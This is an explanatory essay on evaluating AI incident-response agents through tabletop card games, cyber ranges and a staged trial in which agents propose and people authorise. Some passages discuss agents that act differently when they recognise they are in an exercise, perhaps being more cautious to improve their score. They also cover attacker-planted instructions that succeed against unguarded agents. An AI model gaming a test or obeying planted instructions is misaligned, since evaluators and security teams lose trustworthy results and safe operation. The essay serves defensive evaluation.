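A strong claim about an agent can be true even when a weaker one is false. The agent might investigate logs well but lose track of which cards are on cooldown, and a company that only wants help with logs can ignore that failure. The weaker claims matter when the evidence for a stronger one comes from the same games. For example, a comparison between team designs depends on consistent refereeing.

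The supplier's 70% could support the claim that the agents choose relevant investigations if a random player does much worse on the same deck and the captain gives no hints. It can't support the last three claims, because the agents never saw a log, touched a machine or worked with the company's staff. The company should also ask which model played, because the published AutoBnB win rates describe only GPT-4o, and a current model may do much better.

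### The case for tabletops

Organisers can run a tabletop with pen and paper or ordinary office software, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024). For agents, the equivalent is a short program and access to a model. A cyber range takes far more time. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran 134 two-hour attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines and let the network settle for half an hour before each one. That comes to 335 hours, or about two weeks of continuous running, whereas an evaluator could run 134 card games in parallel.

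Mistakes in a tabletop exercise do no damage, so evaluators can let agents fail badly. They can also test how agents respond to an attack on a hospital or a power company without building either one's network. On a cyber range, even the experimenters have to be careful. A technical mishap wiped Nyberg and colleagues' whole network, and they had to restore some of it by hand.

They also acknowledge that their study will be hard for others to repeat, because they cannot share the network or the attacking software. A card deal with stored dice rolls, by contrast, fits in a small file. Software has also made exercises for people more repeatable. Vykopal (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, reports 25 exercises with 743 participants between 2024 and 2026, all on a web platform that runs the scenario automatically.

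The game's lack of realism is useful for studying how agents work together. All the defenders read the same short messages, and none has to write a database query. If a team chooses worse than one agent playing alone, the discussion is a likely cause, because skill with tools plays no part. On a cyber range, a team might lose because one agent locked itself out of its own machine, as a defender did in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiment.

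Tabletops are probably most useful for finding failures. An agent that forgets a rule after five turns, or agrees with whichever colleague spoke first, has failed in easy conditions, and a long incident with thousands of log lines gives it more chances to fail the same way. A good result is weaker evidence, because the easy conditions may explain it. An evaluator can therefore use a tabletop to reject a poor design before paying for a cyber range.

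SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, makes a related argument in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review of four security benchmarks. It criticises tests that give a model a ready-made question and all the relevant evidence, since much of an analyst's skill lies in deciding what to ask. It considers a well-run tabletop closer to reality than a fixed set of questions. Backdoors & Breaches has only part of this advantage, because the defenders decide what to investigate but pick from eleven or twelve named procedures. Each turn therefore resembles a multiple-choice question with a discussion beforehand.

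### What the card game leaves out

Liu acknowledges that the game leaves out the scale and complexity of real networks, the way attackers repeat and change their attacks, and communication across departments during a breach. Each omission makes the game easier.

A defender who plays Endpoint Analysis in effect examines every computer at once. On Nyberg and colleagues' small network, a defender had to choose both an action and which machine to use it on, and a large company has thousands of machines. The four attack cards also stay the same for ten turns, so a team that takes nine turns to find how the attacker got in faces the same attack as a team that finds it immediately. A real intruder might have used that time to steal more data or create another account.

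Other departments appear in the original game only as interruptions. One inject is called "Legal Takes Your Most Skilled Handler Into a Meeting to Explain the Incident", but nobody plays the lawyer, and nobody has to ask the accounts department whether its server can go offline. The 2025 versions of AutoBnB have no injects, so they lack even these interruptions.

Tabletops can include communication with stakeholders and users. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied student teams that spent about 90 minutes on several simultaneous incidents. The teams answered emails from simulated stakeholders and advised users with no technical knowledge, while the software recorded every email and action. Agents could play in the same format, with scripts or another language model supplying the stakeholders' replies.

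The card game also contains no misleading evidence, such as a strange login that turns out to come from an employee on holiday. Nyberg and colleagues measured false alarms by running their monitoring system with no attacker on the network. The average chance of a false alert for each type of attacker action was 1.7% per time step on a quiet network and 3.3% when simulated employees were at work.

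When a failed die roll represents a tool that did not work, the captain announces the failure, but real tools can fail silently. On Nyberg and colleagues' range, some commands to shut down or isolate a machine never ran, for example because a queue was full, yet the defender's software treated them as successful. An early version of the isolation command also stopped the isolated machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. Simulated employees also switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers disabled that behaviour.

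Some evaluations remove incomplete runs on purpose. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reran them in its incident-analysis tests. This makes sense for comparing how well models reason about evidence. But a security operations center (SOC) that buys an agent will get incomplete runs too, so evaluators should report how often they reran a test.

### The cost of acting on a false alarm

In Backdoors & Breaches, the penalty for isolating a healthy system is one lost turn. Barnes's OpenSec tests showed how often language models make false positive containments, and Nyberg and colleagues' score accounts for such actions. It adds a penalty, larger for important machines, for every machine the attacker controls and every machine the defender shuts down or isolates, for as long as the machine stays in that state.

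The study tested three agents, none of which was a language model. Two were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, one of them with false and missing alerts added, and the third followed a fixed rule that reacted to every alert. Five people with log analysis experience did the same task with the same two actions. The table shows average costs with simulated employees at work, so lower figures are better.

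| Defender | Attacker heading straight for the payroll server | Attacker exploring the network |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Trained agent, with false alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent, without false alerts in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the attacker heading for the payroll server, doing nothing cost less than any automated defence. The agent trained without false alerts did worst, and 89% of its cost came from its own shutdowns and blocks. Against the exploring attacker, people's costs were a third of the best agent's. The averages for people are rough because only two faced this attacker and three faced the other, but the choice of people alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

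The paper's abstract says that the reinforcement learning agents defended the system more efficiently overall than the fixed rule. This is true of the agent trained with false alerts, but the other agent cost more than the fixed rule in every setting.

The ranking also depends on how much weight the scoring gives each kind of harm. Against the attacker heading for the payroll server, the better agent would match doing nothing only if that attacker's damage counted about 3.4 times as much as it did, according to a calculation from the published averages. A company using such a result should set its own weights for lost service and stolen data before it sees which agent wins.

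### Does performance in an exercise carry over?

A tabletop exercise might make people better at handling real incidents. Separately, a team's score might predict how well it will handle them. For agents, this predictive value matters more, because a language model learns nothing lasting from a game unless someone trains it on a record of it.

Cybersecurity has little evidence on either. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and reviewed 14 on tabletops in computing. Only three of the 14 dealt with assessing the participants. Without scores, nobody can test whether performance in a tabletop predicts anything. Anwar and Liu planned to count AgentBnB as a success if learners improved between a survey before the game and one after it, but their pilot collected only the later survey.

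Borchers and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which key tasks a team would complete, based on the text of the team's emails and its activity logs. The study covered 76 students in 23 teams. Given one completed task and one uncompleted task, the model rated the completed one as more likely about 80% of the time. But the emails and logs came from the same exercise as the tasks, so the result shows which behaviour accompanies success in a tabletop. The study did not measure the students' later performance in real incidents.

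There is a little more evidence from medicine. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of tabletops for mass-casualty emergencies. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only three looked beyond the exercise. All three looked at results for the organisation, and two also looked at participants' later behaviour.

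One of the three is apparently *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 86 health staff after terrorist attacks in the UK in 2017. Almost all had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing. Two months before the bombing, some had attended Elsa, a regional tabletop exercise, or Socrates, an exercise in which staff practised their roles in real time. Five of the 13 respondents who attended Elsa (38%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who attended Socrates (86%). One responder said they had learned from the exercises to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries.

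Skryabina and colleagues' results rest on the responders' own accounts, although the paper calls them strong objective evidence. The survey compared staff who had attended an exercise with staff who had not on 18 measures, including how well they had performed and how clear their roles were. The groups differed significantly only on how well their training had prepared them personally. The study is also better evidence about Socrates than about tabletops. Prashanth and colleagues class it as a tabletop study, but the scenario they list for it is the one used in Socrates.

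Many of the benefits that the health staff described came from remembering a recently practised plan and recognising colleagues from the exercise. AutoBnB's agents remember neither the plan nor their teammates once a game ends, so even good evidence that tabletops help people would not show that an agent's win rate predicts how well it would perform in a security operations centre.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in individual actions. When the models simulated a discussion between players, the simulated players agreed far too easily, which is a concern for any tabletop meant to test how agents coordinate. The wargame had no real crisis to compare with, so it could not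 show whether the experts or the models would have handled one better.

For software agents, Nyberg and colleagues' experiment is closer to a direct test of transfer. They trained their agents entirely in the simulator and ran them on the range without retraining. The better agent beat the fixed rule, so some of what it learned carried over. The agents differed in whether their training included false and missing alerts, at a rate of 1% each, which suggests a simulator has to include some of the real system's errors. But two agents are too few to show whether simulator scores predict rankings on a range. Both learned from two million practice steps, so we can infer little from their results about a language model that discusses cards.

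### Memorised cards and recognisable exercises

A current model's training data may include the publisher's online detection lists for Backdoors & Breaches and Liu's 2024 paper, which contains the names of all the cards, the captain's instructions and a complete winning game. If a 2026 model beats GPT-4o's win rate, it may be better at investigating, or it may have been trained on more material about the game.

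SentinelLABS found that all four benchmarks it reviewed use well-known material that almost certainly overlaps with models' training data, and that the benchmarks' creators rarely check for this overlap systematically. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* describes two precautions: removing details from the data that might prompt a memorised answer, and using tasks released after each model's training data ends. An evaluator can adapt both to a card game.

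Renaming the cards is the simplest way to test whether agents rely on familiar names. Defenders never see the names of the hidden attack cards, so the evaluator renames the procedures, the revealed cards and the game itself. SIEM Log Analysis, for example, might become "search the combined logs from many machines". The detection lists keep the same links under the new names, and the evaluator rewrites any opening story that appears in the rulebook. Scores should fall if the agents relied on the familiar names, and stay about the same if they know how password attacks show up in logs.

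Shuffling the detection lists can expose a captain that gives away answers. The evaluator swaps procedures throughout the deck so that, for example, Firewall Log Review now detects every attack that Endpoint Analysis used to detect. Each card keeps the same number of detections, and the lists overlap as much as before, so a random player wins just as often on average. But the agents can no longer use memory or real expertise to find the right procedure. If they still win far more often than the random player, the captain is probably helping them.

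The evaluator can also give the defenders the shuffled lists to read. An agent that still chooses the old procedures is relying on its training instead of the rules in front of it. This doesn't show whether the agent memorised the cards or has expertise, because the published lists are mostly sound advice. To tell the two apart, practitioners need to write new attack cards and keep them unpublished. A model that does much better with the published cards than with new ones of similar difficulty has probably memorised some answers.

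Models may also behave differently when they know they are in an exercise. Defenders in AutoBnB always know, because their instructions begin by welcoming them to Backdoors & Breaches and describe the attack as simulated. An agent might isolate machines more freely when no real user can suffer, or more cautiously if it expects restraint to improve its score. People in a tabletop also know that the incident is imaginary, but an evaluator can more easily test how this knowledge affects agents.

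To test whether agents act differently when they are told they are in an exercise, the evaluator runs the same range scenario with two sets of instructions, one that calls it an exercise and one that presents it as ordinary work, and compares how often the agents isolate healthy machines. If the rates differ, results from labelled exercises are a poor guide to behaviour at work. If they don't, the agents may have recognised both as tests, since an unusually tidy network can reveal that it is simulated. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested would catch some of these cases. The comparison can't be used for a game with dice and a ten-turn limit, because such a game can't be presented as ordinary work.

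### Comparing rankings on a tabletop and a range

The most direct way to find out whether tabletop scores predict performance on working machines is to test the same models in both settings. At least ten models should play the same deals, with renamed cards and a code referee, and then defend the same range against the same attacks. Every model needs the same instructions and team design. The evaluator ranks the models by the quality of their choices in the game and by their total cost on the range, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

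*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. With ten models, the correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. This requires the squared differences to add up to 58 or less, so a typical model can move only two or three places between the rankings.

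The evaluator needs at least ten models to compare the rankings. With ten, a measured correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.9, which suggests that the rankings are related but hardly shows how closely. Ten models give about an 80% chance of a significant result if the true correlation is 0.8, but the evaluator needs about 20 for the same chance if it is 0.6.

Too few games can hide a real relationship between tabletop and range results. Suppose the models' true win rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 30 games each, luck adds a standard deviation of about 9 points, so about 55% of the variation in measured win rates reflects real differences between the models. With 100 games each, the share is 80%. If the share were 55% for both the tabletop and the range, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a measured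 correlation of about 0.55 on average, too low to be significant with ten models.

Running the range is the slow part. Testing each of ten models in 30 two-hour runs, with half an hour before each run for the network to settle, would occupy one range for 750 hours, or about a month. The range also needs its own checks. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, the attacking software malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. From then on, they began each day with an attack on an undefended network.

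A high correlation could also occur because some models are better at almost everything. Choosing models of similar age from several developers reduces this problem. Each model should also answer written security questions without tools. If this much cheaper quiz predicts the range ranking as well as the tabletop does, there is no reason to use the tabletop to choose models.

Rankings also don't show whether any model is good enough to use. A tabletop exercise and a cyber range could rank ten models in the same order even if using any of them would be worse than doing nothing.

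### A trial in which agents propose and people authorise

Only work on real incidents can show that agents improve a security team. A trial on real incidents can limit the danger by letting an agent propose actions without giving it the authority to carry them out. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* describes one such design, the Guarded Incident Response Agent (GIRA). The agent proposes a command, and a separate set of checks can block it, rewrite it (for example, as a dry run that changes nothing) or refer it to a person.

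The paper also proposes a protocol for evaluating such systems, which measures the time to detect and mitigate an incident, the blast radius of the agent's actions (how much damage they could spread), the rate of unauthorised actions, and how often instructions planted by an attacker succeed. In 2,250 simulated runs, planted instructions succeeded 64% of the time without the checks and never with all of them. The blast radius fell from 0.736 to 0.145, but mitigation took 4.7 steps instead of 2.4. Checking only the organisation's policy and the format of each command still let 4% of planted instructions succeed.

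A scripted stand-in replaced the language model in these runs, so they test the checks, not any model's judgement. If the runs were split equally among the paper's nine configurations, each had 250, and no successes in 250 runs is consistent with a true success rate of about 1%. The simulator used four classes of planted instructions, and an attacker who had studied the checks might find another class that works.

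A company could introduce agents in four stages:

1. The agents investigate closed incidents from the company's private records. Analysts compare their proposals with what the original investigation established.
2. The agents read live alerts, but the software hides their proposals from the analysts on duty. Reviewers grade the proposals after each case closes.
3. Analysts see the proposals that pass the automatic checks and decide whether to authorise each one.
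4. The agents carry out a short list of easily reversible actions without asking, such as blocking a web domain for an hour. Everything else still needs an analyst's approval.

Before each stage, the company sets limits on the number of false positive containments and the number of planted instructions that succeed. If the agents exceed these limits, the company returns to the previous stage. Hiding the proposals also helps because the agents work on real alerts, with no sign that the work is an exercise.

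Once analysts can see the proposals, the company can randomly assign shifts to work with or without them. Randomly assigning individual incidents would be less reliable, because analysts might apply an agent's idea to the next incident. Detecting a fall in false positive containment from 10% to 5% of incidents, with 80% power, takes about 430 incidents in each group, and more if incidents in the same shift tend to be alike. Few companies have that many serious incidents in a year, so several may have to run the trial together. The companies should also record how long analysts spend reading proposals.

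Requiring analysts to authorise the agents' proposals protects the company only if the analysts examine what they approve, and they may stop looking closely after weeks of sound proposals. The trial can measure how often they catch bad proposals by mixing in some deliberately wrong ones, which the software refuses to carry out even if an analyst approves them. If the analysts reject 90 out of 100, their true rejection rate is probably between 83% and 94%. At a rate of 90%, they would still approve about five of the harmful proposals if the agents made 50 in a year.
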